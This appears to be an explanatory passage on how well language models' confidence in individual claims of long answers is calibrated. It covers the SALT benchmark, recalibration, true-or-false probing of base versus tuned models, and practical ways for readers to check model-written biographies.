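Measuring confidence claim by claim is difficult because it requires deciding where each claim begins and whether it is true. Many benchmarks use another language model for both, and its mistakes can distort the results. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this with SALT, a benchmark of long answers that a program can check exactly.

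SALT's main results cover six tasks: two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting a program's output, logical deduction, listing certain words from a passage, and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. Each number, word or letter counts as one item, and the 1,748 problems contain about 55,000 items. SALT tested 40 instruction-tuned models and 15 reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no base models.

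One measure of a model's confidence in an item is the average probability of its tokens. The calibration error of this measure was about 20 percentage points near the start of an answer and above 50 by the end. For example, confidence might stay at 90% while accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. The models were in fact less accurate later in their answers, and their token probabilities did not fall enough to reflect this.

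The scoring may account for part of the rise. SALT compares the answer with the solution position by position, so a model that skips one DNA letter may have most of the later letters marked wrong, even if it pairs each one correctly. There would be no reason to expect its token probabilities to fall. Amit and colleagues found that allowing for such shifts changed the results on some tasks. In a biography, by contrast, leaving out a sentence does not make the later ones false.

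Recalibration greatly reduced the error. The most effective method grouped items by their raw confidence and replaced each score with the share of correct items in that group, measured on separate answers. The error started high, but fell quickly and stayed much lower for most of the answer. However, the researchers fitted this correction separately for each model, task and prompt style, using answers they had already marked, and someone reading a single biography has no such data.

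The correction also made items harder to rank by confidence, because it gave every item in a group the same score. Even before the correction, many models had only a 45% to 70% chance of scoring a correct item above a wrong one from the same answer, when guessing would achieve 50%. A recalibrated score can therefore show roughly how many items are wrong without showing which ones.

Amit and colleagues also changed earlier letters in the models' DNA answers and had the models regenerate a later letter. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered the chance that the later letter was right by an average of 23 percentage points, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 12. Each correct letter depends only on its partner in the question, so the earlier errors did not change the correct answer. This is further evidence that mistakes in the context can cause more mistakes. But wrong letters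 may also make it harder for a model to find its place in the sequence, which is not a problem in ordinary prose.

### Asking a model about a single claim

One can also show a model the claim, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the answer "true". This avoids the problem of paraphrases that arises when using the probability of the original words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this method on the multiple-choice questions described earlier, asking about each of the four options in turn. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points and the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the truth (1 for a correct option, 0 for a wrong one). The tuned models used their chat format.

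| Model | Calibration error, base | Squared error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Squared error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.1 | 0.193 | 23.3 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 2.7 | 0.099 | 11.3 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 16.4 | 0.173 | 21.4 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 13.3 | 0.142 | 19.4 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.1 | 0.188 | 65.5 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 4.3 | 0.180 | 31.8 | 0.317 |

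The base models were better calibrated in every case, but that does not always make their judgements useful. One option in four is correct, so a model that always gave 25% would be perfectly calibrated, with a squared error of 0.1875. The smaller Gemma base model had almost exactly this error, so its judgements did little to separate true options from false ones. The larger Llama base model's error was much lower, so its judgements were informative.

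Asking the models to state a percentage in words worked much worse. The calibration error averaged 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also compared base and tuned models on three reasoning benchmarks and found that tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

The probability a tuned model assigns to "true" also depends on whether a claim is presented as the model's own or the user's. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that probability was 16 points higher on average when the same answer was presented as the model's own. Presenting it as the user's reduced the calibration error by about 10 points.

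Another method, claim-conditioned probability, takes the likely alternatives to each token in the original text and uses a separate model to sort them into those that agree with the claim and those that contradict it. If the text says "She was born in Lyon", for example, the alternative "Paris" would contradict the claim. This is meant to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording, but the probabilities still depend on the earlier text. Müller and colleagues found both this method and true-or-false questions poorly calibrated on long scientific answers, unlike agreement among repeated samples.

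None of these studies measures confidence in the individual claims in factual prose written by a base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models on answer options, Müller and colleagues tested them only on single-letter answers, and SALT did not include them. Advice about biographies written by a base model therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

### What a reader can do

Resampling is good at exposing guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader can do the same for a biography by generating it several times from the original prompt and comparing the claims. A claim that appears in only one version may still be true, because the others may have left the subject out. Asking the same short question repeatedly makes the answers easier to compare.

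How often new samples agree on a claim depends on where they start. If a reader keeps the sentence that calls the physicist a chemist and regenerates only what follows, 90% of the versions that mention a prize will agree on chemistry. If the reader starts before that mistake, about 11% will. Using more samples also makes the estimate more precise. If the model would give an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share will typically be off by about 14 points among ten samples and about 6 points among 50.

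Resampling misses errors that the model makes consistently, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1.

Asking about one claim in a fresh context removes the influence of the rest of the biography. It can reveal a claim the model generated only because it fit an earlier mistake, and it needs fewer samples. The question should leave the answer open, as in "What was her profession?", because "Was she a chemist?" repeats the possible error. A base model also needs a few example questions and answers first, so that an answer is the natural continuation. But the same model produces the fresh answer, so if it learned a fact wrongly, that answer will usually be wrong too.

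Checking a source can catch these consistent errors, because the evidence does not come from the model. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a model summarises a document, there is no statistical reason for it to contradict that document, since one can compare each claim with the text and remove any that conflict with it. But sources can be wrong, and many websites may copy the same mistake. Facts that appear only once in the training text are likely to be hard to find elsewhere, so the claims most at risk of error may take the longest to check. The model's references need checking too. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing nonexistent court cases that a model had generated.

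Few readers will check every claim, and checking a few at random often misses the false ones. If 2 of the 20 claims in a biography are false, a reader who checks five at random will miss both 55% of the time. It is better to start with claims that other claims depend on, such as the subject's identity and profession, and then check those that differ between samples. Important claims need checking against a source even if they are the same in every sample.
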